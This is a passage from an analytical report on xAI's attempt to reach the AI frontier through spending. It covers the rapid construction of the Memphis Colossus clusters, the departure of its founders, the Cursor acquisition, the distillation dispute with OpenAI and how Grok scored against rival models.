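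To deal with selection, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states' courts enforce non-compete agreements. These differences affect who can move but should not otherwise raise the hiring firm's productivity. Their results suggest that AI workers bring valuable know-how to their new employers, and that its value depends on where they learned it. This fits frontier laboratories fairly well, since building models also relies on many small experiments. But raising a retailer's productivity is much easier than training a frontier model.

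Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, examined AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They ranked firms by their AI hires, giving extra weight to hires from companies that were also good at attracting AI workers. They then matched 136 firms that had risen sharply in the ranking with similar firms that had not. The two groups' market values had followed similar paths before the rise, but afterwards the rising firms were worth about 10 percent more than their matches. Their revenue also grew, although the evidence for higher profits was weaker.

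This looks more favorable to hiring than the share price falls that Groysberg and colleagues found, but it isn't clear that the hiring caused the gain. Li and colleagues point out that a firm with improving prospects may attract both workers and investors. They also found that the top firms changed more from year to year in hiring AI workers than in hiring other workers. In the United States, an average of 73 percent of the top firms in AI hiring kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent for other workers. So newcomers can apparently break into the market for AI talent, though these figures don't show how they fare afterward.

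The evidence on frontier laboratories is mostly descriptive. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that the most technically important people seldom stay at one laboratory for long, citing the founders of Anthropic, who had spent two to four years at OpenAI. It argues that laboratories constantly absorb new talent while losing operational understanding, but it does not measure what people produced before or after they moved.

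### What carries over to AI research

AI researchers who change employers keep access to far more of what they work with than analysts did. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. A researcher who changes laboratories can still read the same papers and often use the same open-source software. This should reduce the loss in performance after a move, but it probably doesn't eliminate it. Heart surgeons also share published methods and standard equipment, yet the benefit of their recent practice at one hospital did not carry over to another. AI researchers may depend on a laboratory's private tools, logbooks and on-call teams as surgeons depend on a hospital's nurses.

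Unlike analysts, researchers can also bring knowledge of a leading laboratory's unpublished failures. That can save a newcomer a lot of computing, even if they do no good work afterwards. Most of that benefit should come early because AI know-how becomes obsolete quickly, but the drop in performance after a move also comes early. Star analysts needed about two years to recover after moving to a similar bank. A similar delay would take up most of the time available to a newcomer that hopes to reach the frontier within two or three years.

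Leading AI researchers are harder to compare with star analysts because their pay can be so much higher. Star analysts earned $2 million to $5 million a year at the time. In 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million, and in October of that year it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Such pay can surely attract people, and spreading it over several years may keep them for a while. But despite their own high pay, 36 percent of the analysts left the banks that had hired them within three years, and another 29 percent left in the next two. At Lehman Brothers, analysts stayed with a research director they liked for 25 to 30 percent less than rivals paid. After he left in 1992, the working environment changed, and 30 of the 72 analysts left in one 15-month period.

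For a newcomer, the least promising approach is probably to hire stars one at a time from different laboratories and ask them to build something new together. They would arrive without their old colleagues and find few established routines. Hiring groups who have already trained large models together looks better, especially if their leaders stay. Even then, the newcomer might need more people than an established laboratory to do the same work, and might have to replace them more often.

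## The construction record: how the Memphis cluster was built in months

A newcomer that has hired good researchers still needs a cluster for them to work on. xAI trained Grok 2 on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, and Musk wanted 100,000 for Grok 3. Musk said in NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer* that he was quoted 18 to 24 months for the data center and thought waiting that long would mean certain defeat. xAI's *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis* gives the quote as 24 months. Neither account names the firm that provided it. Musk also argued on X that being faster than any other AI company was "the only way to catch up", as Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race* reported.

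### From an empty factory to a data center

xAI had no time to put up a building, so it looked for an empty one in good condition. Musk settled on Memphis in March 2024, after the company had considered seven or eight other sites. The appliance maker Electrolux had closed a factory there in 2020, leaving 785,000 square feet under one roof. The factory could shelter the computers, but it had nowhere near enough electricity or cooling for 100,000 GPUs.

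Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), which draws on satellite images, company statements and permits, dates the start of construction to 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site. The first mobile generators appear to have arrived in about May, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. The first racks of computers came around 3 July, and training began on part of the cluster on 22 July.

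On an ordinary project, the computers arrive after crews have finished the power, cooling and cabling. xAI overlapped these jobs. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, describes watching crews move huge power cables into place during construction. In August, weeks after training first began, Kennedy met some of the people installing the network cables. The layout probably made this easier, because the GPUs sit in four halls of about 25,000 each and one hall could run while crews finished the others.

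### What the suppliers did

Nvidia supplied the GPUs and most of the network. The server makers Supermicro and Dell each supplied about half of the racks. More is known about Supermicro's half because Supermicro sponsored Kennedy's tour and xAI allowed filming only around Supermicro's equipment. Musk's team also reviewed the footage in advance, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, so the tour is a good source on the machinery but not on anything that went wrong.

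Each Supermicro rack holds eight servers with eight GPUs apiece, so the first 100,000 GPUs needed about 1,560 racks. Liquid runs through metal blocks on the chips and carries their heat to a unit at the bottom of the rack. That unit transfers the heat to the building's water, which flows outside to chillers and comes back cool. Fans push the remaining heat through the rack's rear door, which works like a car radiator. Very little heat escapes into the hall, so xAI did not have to install massive air handlers in an old factory.

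Supermicro assembled its racks in San Jose before shipping them, so customers could "plug and play", as its chief executive, Charles Liang, put it (Gerut, 2025, *Super Micro CEO Charles Liang said he teamed up*). Workers in California could put servers together while crews in Memphis laid pipes and cables. The Memphis crews then mainly had to connect each finished rack to water, electricity and the network. This also let xAI repeat one standard job instead of designing each hall separately.

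Connecting the racks was still a lot of work, since each server has nine network links, or about 112,500 for the whole cluster. Coordinating so many GPUs is also difficult, because they exchange results at the same moments and the streams of data can collide. xAI used Nvidia's Spectrum-X, a version of Ethernet that adds controls to steer data around congestion. NVIDIA (2024) stated that Spectrum-X kept data moving at 95 percent of capacity while xAI was training Grok, and that standard Ethernet would reach only 60 percent. Nvidia was advertising its own product, but if the claim is even roughly right, xAI bought a solution to one of the hardest problems in running a large cluster.

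The companies disagree about who gets the credit. Nvidia named xAI and itself as the builders, Liang named Musk and Supermicro, and xAI wrote that it had taken the project into its own hands. Kennedy's explanation, a "surge of experts" from different firms working together, fits the earlier point that Penrose's limit on growth is weaker in construction.

### The 122 days, the 19 days and the 92 days

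Musk announced that the cluster was built in 122 days but gave no start date. The count began on 22 March if it ended on 22 July, or on 1 May if it ended on 31 August.

The evidence favors counting the 122 days from around 1 May to the start of September. Musk gave that figure on 2 September, when he posted that xAI had brought the cluster online "this weekend". A start around 1 May also fits the new road in late April and the arrival of the generators. The case for a July end date is that Musk had chosen the site in March and announced the start of training on 22 July, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (2024) reported. Hetzner wrote that xAI selected the site only in June, but that was when the public heard about it. Counting from Musk's decision in March to the start of September gives more than five months.

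Counting from 1 May, xAI spent about nine weeks preparing the building before the first racks arrived. It then took 19 days to begin training and another 40 to reach what Musk called completion.

Nvidia's figure of 19 days covers the time from when the first rack rolled onto the floor to the start of training. Musk used the same figure in an interview in July, according to The Stack, so the period must have ended by about 22 July. Some accounts misreport it as the time xAI took to install all 100,000 GPUs, and others as the time from the first idea to the start of construction. Such a short interval suggests that power, water and network connections were ready for at least some racks when they arrived.

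xAI also says that it took 92 days to double the cluster to about 200,000 GPUs, a figure that Data Center Frontier repeats without dates. Counting from the end of August, the doubling would have finished around 1 December. Epoch AI puts it at 17 February 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Perhaps the company started counting later, or perhaps it had installed the chips some time before it mentioned using them. Either way, the cluster doubled in less than six months.

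### How many chips worked together at first

Musk's post in July described a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, but most of them cannot have been running. *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live*, in Data Center Dynamics, cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that about 32,000 were running, with the rest due by the end of the year.

The electricity supply points to a similar number. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, at first thought the cluster could not be running, because the site was drawing 7 megawatts (MW) from the grid, enough for about 4,000 GPUs. He then saw 14 mobile generators of 2.5 MW each in satellite images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's new World's Fastest AI data center*. With about 8 MW from the grid, the total supply was 43 MW. At Patel's ratio of GPUs to power, that would run about 25,000 GPUs, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for 11 August.

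There was doubt about September too. Epoch AI accepts the figure of 100,000 GPUs for 2 September, the date of Musk's post. But two anonymous people who knew about xAI's chip order and the site's power capacity told reporters at the time that they believed fewer than half of the chips were running, largely because of limits on power or networking gear. Later that month, Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* reported, also from anonymous sources, that all 100,000 had run at the same time for the first time that week. If they were right, it took nearly five months from 1 May to get the whole cluster running together. That is still much faster than the time Musk had been quoted, so the doubts affect the exact build time more than the conclusion.

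### Electricity as the bottleneck

The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, expected the cluster to need up to 150 MW. In July 2024 the grid supplied about 8 MW, and the existing substation could carry no more than about 50 MW. A new 150 MW substation was due in the fourth quarter. If xAI had waited for it, the racks would have stood idle for months.

xAI brought in natural gas generators and turbines to produce power on site, which led to a long dispute over permits. This equipment must have supplied most of the electricity at first. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s and their servers need 139 MW before cooling, so even with 50 MW from the grid, xAI had to generate about 90 MW itself.

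xAI also placed Megapacks, large batteries made by Tesla, between the power supply and the computers to absorb sudden swings in demand. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so their demand for power jumps and drops within milliseconds. According to Kennedy, these swings put enough stress on the system to make it less reliable. The batteries made it easier to run a cluster on small generators, though they can't replace a power station.

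The utilities approved 150 MW of grid power in late 2024. Data Center Frontier describes a staged delivery, with some power from the old substation and some from a new one. A utility document cited by Cleanview shows xAI receiving the full 150 MW by May 2025 and asking for another 150 MW. In return, xAI agreed that the utility could cut its supply when the grid was under stress.

Building quickly had drawbacks that a slower builder might have avoided. xAI paid for temporary generators and then for a permanent connection, and it replaced the cooling system within two years. Epoch AI's images show xAI removing air-cooled chillers and adding large cooling towers from September 2025. By February 2026, all the chillers were disconnected or gone. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster's usable computing power fell by about a quarter for some weeks during the change. These drawbacks look like time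 compression diseconomies, though xAI may have planned to change the cooling anyway. Because xAI was in a hurry, the speed was probably worth them.

### What Musk's other companies contributed

The main objection to treating Colossus as proof of what money can do is that xAI also had help from Tesla, SpaceX and X, the other companies Musk ran. Another rich newcomer would not have had that help.

Chips are the clearest example. In 2024, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all competing for H100s. According to an internal Nvidia memo from December 2023, seen by CNBC, Musk had redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X. Hetzner also writes that xAI took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla. It isn't clear how many of these chips ended up in Memphis. Twelve thousand would be 12 percent of the first 100,000 there, but about half of those that seem to have been running in July. Musk was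 also a valued customer who had talked of spending $3 billion to $4 billion on Nvidia's hardware in 2024 for Tesla alone. A buyer with the same budget but no history with Nvidia might have had to wait longer.

The batteries are weaker evidence. Tesla sells Megapacks to anyone, so another newcomer could have bought them. Musk may have been able to move xAI up the queue, but none of the accounts of the build shows that he did.

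Musk's companies also supplied people and experience. His July post thanked a team from X as well as xAI's own, though it did not describe what they had done. Tesla and SpaceX had built large factories quickly, and Musk brought a way of working from them. Hetzner quotes him saying that any given thing can go faster than people think, and xAI wrote that it had questioned everything. This experience is organizational depth, but in building things rather than training models. A newcomer might get some of it by hiring an experienced construction manager, but that manager probably would not have the authority to make a multibillion-dollar decision in about a week.

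Still, most of what saved time could be bought or leased. xAI leased the building, ordered the racks and network from suppliers, and brought in mobile generators. A newcomer without Musk's companies could have done the same if it could get the chips. It might have taken a few months longer but would still have beaten the original quote. Liang's estimate that such a data center usually takes a year or longer is a fairer comparison than 24 months, though he had a commercial interest as a seller of racks.

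### Colossus 2

A second build in Memphis tests whether xAI's first was luck. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in another part of the city, and about 100 adjacent acres, on 7 March 2025. By 22 August xAI had installed 119 chillers there, enough for about 200 MW.

The grid could not deliver enough electricity in time, as Scientific American reported, so xAI again generated its own. This time it put the turbines on the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line, and ran power lines to the data center. It relied heavily on rented equipment. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which owns gas turbines, had about 400 MW of them serving xAI's two sites by September 2025.

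Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks the site's growth to August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Centers* gives the figures for late November. The table measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the newer chips. IT power is the electricity capacity for the computers, excluding cooling.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | Colossus | 25,000 | 35 MW |
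| 2 September 2024 | Colossus | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| 22 July 2025 | Colossus | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| 19 October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

xAI got faster with practice. It needed about ten months to bring the first site to 278 MW and less than eight to bring the second to 239 MW. Between October 2025 and June 2026, it added another 707 MW, or roughly 90 MW a month. That probably reflects better finances as well as experience, but it suggests that by its second project xAI had some depth of its own in construction. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its share sale, calls the approach vertical integration "from shovels to tokens". It also states that available power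 and a building ready to use it determine how quickly the company can add computing.

Epoch AI took its chip counts from SpaceX's prospectus and checked them against the cooling equipment and turbines visible in images, so its estimates are not fully independent of the company. The margin of error is wider where Epoch AI had to estimate power from cooling equipment alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

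In its original prospectus, SpaceX described itself as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". But the gigawatt was the total for both sites, and in April 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at only about half a gigawatt. Colossus 2 probably passed a gigawatt on its own later that year.

Musk's forecasts have tended to come true late. In July 2024 he hoped to release Grok 3 by December, and xAI released it in February 2025. His goal of a million GPUs was still unmet in mid-2026, when the two sites had at least 670,000. xAI's chief financial officer has spoken of eventually reaching 2 gigawatts in the area. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 1.9 gigawatts.

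### How other companies' build times compare

Large AI data centers usually take much longer than 122 days to build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes Epoch AI's database, gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation. But the database concentrates on sites of around a gigawatt, and the first Colossus cluster was about a seventh of that size and used an existing building. Colossus 2 is a better comparison, and it went from cleared land to 946 MW in less than 16 months, which is within the range, near its fast end.

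In a closer comparison, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. They stopped counting xAI's time when the cooling was in place, though, and they note that chips start running some time after a building is ready. Epoch AI dates the first working cluster at Colossus 2 to October, about two months later. Even if xAI took the full eight months and the 15 months also ends at cooling, xAI was nearly twice as fast.

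Colossus 2's lead in size has been less secure. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI ranked it second, behind the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. By the end of the month, Epoch had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and put it first again, with New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Given the margin of error, the order of the first two is uncertain. Ranked by planned final size, Colossus 2 is fifth, behind sites that Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta expect to finish in 2028.

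Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Oracle owns the one in Abilene, so Anthropic and OpenAI got clusters of this size without having to build them themselves. The Information reported that xAI's speed in building its first cluster initially caused anxiety and confusion among leaders at rivals such as OpenAI. Two years later, several of those rivals had data centers larger than that first cluster.

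## The staffing record: whom xAI hired, what it acquired and who left

Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure at xAI, left for OpenAI in mid-2024, around the time that training began in Memphis, and xAI finished the cluster without him. He was the first of Musk's eleven co-founders to leave, and by the end of March 2026 the other ten had left too.

### The founding team

Most of the founders came from established AI laboratories. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, had worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at a professional level. Jimmy Ba, from the University of Toronto, had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a method of adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) calls that paper the most cited in AI. Christian Szegedy, from Google, had co-invented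 batch normalization, which makes large networks easier to train. Greg Yang, from Microsoft, had worked out how to tune a small model and use the same settings on a much larger one, so he brought some of the knowledge about small experiments that newcomers tend to lack.

Ross Nordeen managed technical programs for Tesla's self-driving team before joining xAI, where he reported directly to Musk, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*.

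The founders also led much of the work, including pretraining (the main training run), reasoning and image generation. The table lists the founders in the order they left.

| Founder | Came from | Work at xAI | Left | Reason stated or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | Research | February 2025 | None reported |
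| Igor Babuschkin | Google DeepMind | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | Research | January 2026 | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | Google | Reasoning | 9 February 2026 | Ready for a "next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Reported tension over demands for better models |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Macrohard, an AI agent project | Late February 2026 | None reported |
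| Zihang Dai | Google | Senior technical staff | Mid-March 2026 | Reportedly pushed out |
| Guodong Zhang | Google DeepMind | Image and video generation | 12 March 2026 | Musk reportedly blamed him for the coding product |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google DeepMind | Pretraining | Late March 2026 | None reported |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Operations, under Musk | 27 March 2026, reported the next day | None reported |

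Press accounts differ on some details. Il Sole 24 Ore, for example, names Zhang as the head of pretraining, while The Next Web names Kroiss.

### How unusual the losses were

Counting from March 2023, the median founder stayed about 35 months. That isn't short for this industry, given that Anthropic's founders had spent only two to four years at OpenAI. After two years, nine of xAI's eleven founders were still there. Unusually, seven founders left in less than seven weeks, from Wu on 9 February to Nordeen on 27 March. A laboratory can probably absorb the loss of one leader if the others know what that person was doing, but xAI lost the heads of reasoning, research, image generation and pretraining almost together.

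OpenAI has also lost most of its founders, but that took nearly nine years. All seven of the people who founded Anthropic in 2021 were still there four years later. These are tiny samples, and founders may not be typical of the people who do most of the work.

Less is known about the rest of xAI's staff. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted at least six other researchers who left in the few weeks before 11 February, and noted that high turnover is common in AI but its scale at xAI was unusual. The company had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering within a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that about a dozen senior engineers had left by mid-March. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many of the founders' deputies stayed, which may matter more than how many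 founders did. If the people who had diagnosed failing training runs were still there, xAI kept more of its know-how than the table suggests.

### The review and the reorganizations

The day after Ba left, Musk divided xAI into four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard. He told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He presented the departures as part of a planned reorganization and said that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones.

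Musk then brought in managers and engineers from SpaceX and Tesla to review the staff's work. These "fixers", as the Financial Times called them, dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate, according to Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026). The Daily Star's *Elon Musk fires more xAI co-founders* reports that Musk blamed Zhang for problems with the coding product and took away his main duties before he left.

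On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. He compared the rebuilding to an earlier overhaul of Tesla. He acknowledged that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reviewers concentrated on the quality of xAI's training data and saw it as one cause of the delays in coding. If they were right, xAI was weak at a step where judgement matters a great deal and a large budget is of limited help. The previous September, the company had laid off 500 people who labelled and checked training data. The layoffs may have made the problem worse, but it isn't clear that any of those people worked on data for coding. The reviewers may also have been wrong. Some of them presumably knew about training data, because Tesla trains its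 own driving software, but rocket engineers would have had less relevant experience.

In April, Michael Nicolls, a senior executive at SpaceX's satellite internet business, became xAI's president. In May, Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and xAI dismissed another ten people and restructured the Grok team. The Information reported in *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* that by September Musk had replaced several leaders of the data center team with executives from the rocket and satellite businesses. That team had the best record in the organization, and the replacements followed some concerns about civil engineering.

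Of the four areas Musk set up in February, Macrohard was reportedly paused within about five weeks, and Imagine lost most of its staff in November. Penrose's argument suggests that reorganizing this often harms a firm even when each change is sensible, and xAI had fewer and fewer people left to show new managers how the firm worked.

### Recruitment, pay and lawsuits

Musk tried to replace the people he had lost. He hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. He also wrote that he and a colleague were going back through rejected applications, and apologized to talented people whom xAI had turned down, some without an interview. Apparently xAI had lacked good judgement in hiring as well as candidates.

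Little is public about what xAI paid its staff. In a complaint filed in August 2025, the company said Xuechen Li, a former engineer, had sold about $7 million of xAI stock before leaving. xAI's founders could presumably have earned a great deal elsewhere, given what Meta was reportedly offering leading researchers, so money alone was unlikely to keep them.

The complaint accused Li of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to get xAI's secrets. A federal judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged enough about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to amend it. The suits suggest that xAI thought its know-how could leave with its staff. This is hard to prevent in California, where employers generally can't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.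 That helps a newcomer recruit experienced people quickly, but also helps rivals hire them back, as OpenAI did with Kosic.

### Why the founders left

This record can be read as evidence that bought teams don't stay together. The Next Web argues that xAI's problems were organizational, not financial, because people left just as it gained a $250 billion valuation and access to SpaceX's resources. Research on star analysts supports this reading. Musk had recruited people from half a dozen employers to start something new, and the analysts' performance suffered most after that kind of move. But the departures show only that xAI failed to keep one group. They don't establish The Next Web's further claim that no amount of capital can rebuild a research culture once its creators have gone, because another group might be able to do the work.

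Alternatively, a different owner with the same money might have kept the team. Futurism's *Back to One* reports that sources told the Financial Times people were quitting because of burnout and that the turnover was destroying morale. Yang wrote that he had probably caught Lyme disease long before, but noticed symptoms only after he pushed himself "hard building xAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). Twitter lost roughly 80 percent of its workforce within months of Musk's purchase. SpaceX told investors that Musk is the driving force behind its success but that his other companies divide his attention, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026).

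The merger and the share sale may also have contributed to the departures. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, and all seven remaining founders had left within eight weeks. Kim found that about a third of employees of acquired startups leave in the first year, although that figure excludes founders. SpaceX paid in its own shares, which it was about to list on the stock market. Founders who could expect to sell soon had less financial reason to stay, but the table doesn't list this as a reason for any departure.

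The timing fits the second reading better. A team bound to fall apart would probably not have kept nine of its eleven founders for two years and then lost most of them just after a merger. Some of the departures were also a result of xAI's lag in coding and can't have caused it, because its coding product was already behind when Musk began pushing people out.

Still, the two readings overlap. Newcomers that rely on money usually do so because they are in a hurry, and hurry puts pressure on staff. The Next Web says that Musk's management produces extraordinary results in hardware but seems to work less well in research, where valuable people can easily leave. Musk's power to decide within days helped xAI build Colossus, but he also used it to sideline a founder over one product. A more patient owner might have kept more of the team but would have given up some speed. The departures are therefore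 only weak evidence against capital in general, and better evidence that hiring a star team does not by itself create a lasting organization.

### The purchase of Cursor

After losing its own team, xAI turned to buying a working company. In April 2026, SpaceX secured the option to either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. In June it chose to buy Cursor, and the deal closed on 14 August.

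Fortune (2026) reported that the goal was a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Martin Peers argued in The Information in April that Musk would consider the purchase mainly because xAI couldn't catch up with the leaders in coding. He also asked what SpaceX had got for the $250 billion it paid for xAI.

A group that advises union pension funds later raised a similar question with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), the group complained that SpaceX had left the founders' departures and Musk's plan to rebuild out of its share-sale filing. It suggested that SpaceX might need to test whether xAI's assets had lost value. The group owned no SpaceX stock and had already warned investors against buying it, but its question was fair, because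 if much of the price was for the team, SpaceX no longer had much of what it had paid for.

SpaceX's capital let it make an offer for Cursor that few newcomers could match. It paid about double the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November. The price, paid entirely in shares, was only about 2.3 percent of SpaceX's market value in mid-June.

SpaceX also avoided some of the usual problems with acquisitions. The two companies were already training a model together before the purchase, so the teams had some experience working with each other. Michael Truell, who had led Cursor, became xAI's chief product officer. That is encouraging because Kim found that startup employees are less likely to leave when their founders stay together. But the deal closed less than four months ago, so it is too soon to judge whether the team will stay.

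Cursor also filled only part of the gap. Many developers used it, and Dierickx and Cool would expect those users' suggestions to help xAI improve its products. But Cursor had relied on OpenAI's models for nearly four years, and it was facing much tougher competition from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff knew how to build a good coding tool, which is different from knowing how to pretrain a frontier model, so they were not obviously suited to replace Kroiss and his fellow founders.

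### Learning from OpenAI's models

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is a cheaper way to acquire know-how than buying a company. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok. He added that AI companies generally distill one another's models. OpenAI treats his testimony as an admission that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service, which OpenAI says are similar to xAI's own.

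"Partly" could mean anything from a minor role in one stage of training to a large part of Grok's ability, and there is no public estimate of how much Grok gained. The admission still complicates the case for capital, because any success Grok has had may depend to some extent on OpenAI's years of work as well as on xAI's spending. If other laboratories distill too, as Musk claimed, they have had the same help. A newcomer can learn from distillation how a good model answers, but not which experiments failed or what to try next. If it depends on distillation, it has to wait for a rival to release something better, and the rival may find a way to block the practice.

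### AI agents as staff

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, might also substitute for experienced staff. If agents can do a laboratory's work, a newcomer could rent as much labour as it can afford. Reflection AI has already used one to find flaws in its training tasks, which would otherwise take people many hours.

Two of xAI's founders seemed to expect agents to do far more. *Leadership Shakeup Deepens at xAI as Two Co Founders Exit*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes their farewell posts. Wu wrote that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains". Ba thought AI systems would probably begin improving themselves in a continuing loop within twelve months. Both had led research at xAI, so they were well placed to judge, though a farewell post is not a careful forecast. If they were right, a newcomer needs fewer people to catch up, but its best people also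 need less from their employer and have more reason to leave and start something small.

Musk had wanted xAI to build such labour itself through Macrohard, a project to create an agent that could do anything a white-collar worker can do. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the loss of staff stalled the project and that it was paused after Pohlen left. Agents evidently could not replace the people building them then, though they have improved a great deal since.

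Even very good agents would not remove every advantage of an established laboratory. Agents work better with good information, and an older laboratory can give its agents years of records of what failed, while a newcomer has few such records. Agents may therefore make up for a shortage of engineers more easily than for a lack of experience.

Renting agents from a competitor also makes a company dependent on that competitor. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the Cursor purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and cited Musk's testimony about xAI. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, and planned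 to withhold new models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra.

The cutoff never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and reached a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. The companies have not published the terms, but these protections would presumably make distillation harder.

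The dispute was about a product for outside developers, who could have kept using OpenAI's models there by paying OpenAI directly. It doesn't show that xAI's own researchers relied on those models. But a newcomer that did its research with a rival's agents would face the same risk, and could lose the agents doing much of its work in eleven weeks. SpaceX had Grok to fall back on. A newcomer without a good model of its own would have to find another supplier or use open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw once the newcomer has downloaded them.

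## Benchmark results and incidents: how Grok compared with rival models

Less than two years after xAI was founded, one of its models scored as well as any released rival on a hard science test. Its models led again in July 2025, fell well behind over the following winter, and were about two months behind the leaders in August 2026. The newest general release, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September 2026. xAI was training Grok 5 in May 2026 but has not released it. On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning but that he was not impressed with its current state, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

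### The models and their scores

The table compares each main Grok model with the best rival at the time. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, and experts with PhDs answer about 65 percent of them correctly. LMArena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. GDPval tests office work, and its Elo ratings also come from pairwise comparisons. The index averages the results of a set of tests that the company Artificial Analysis runs on every model under the same conditions. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates of the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

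| Model | Released | Training compute | Test | Grok's score | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | 3 × 10²⁴ | MMLU | 73.0% | GPT-4, 86.4% |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ | GPQA | 56.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59.4% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | GPQA Diamond | 80.2% | o3-mini, 79.7% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Artificial Analysis index | 73 | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 |
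| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | No estimate | LMArena | 1,483 | Gemini 3 Pro, 1,501 (a day later) |
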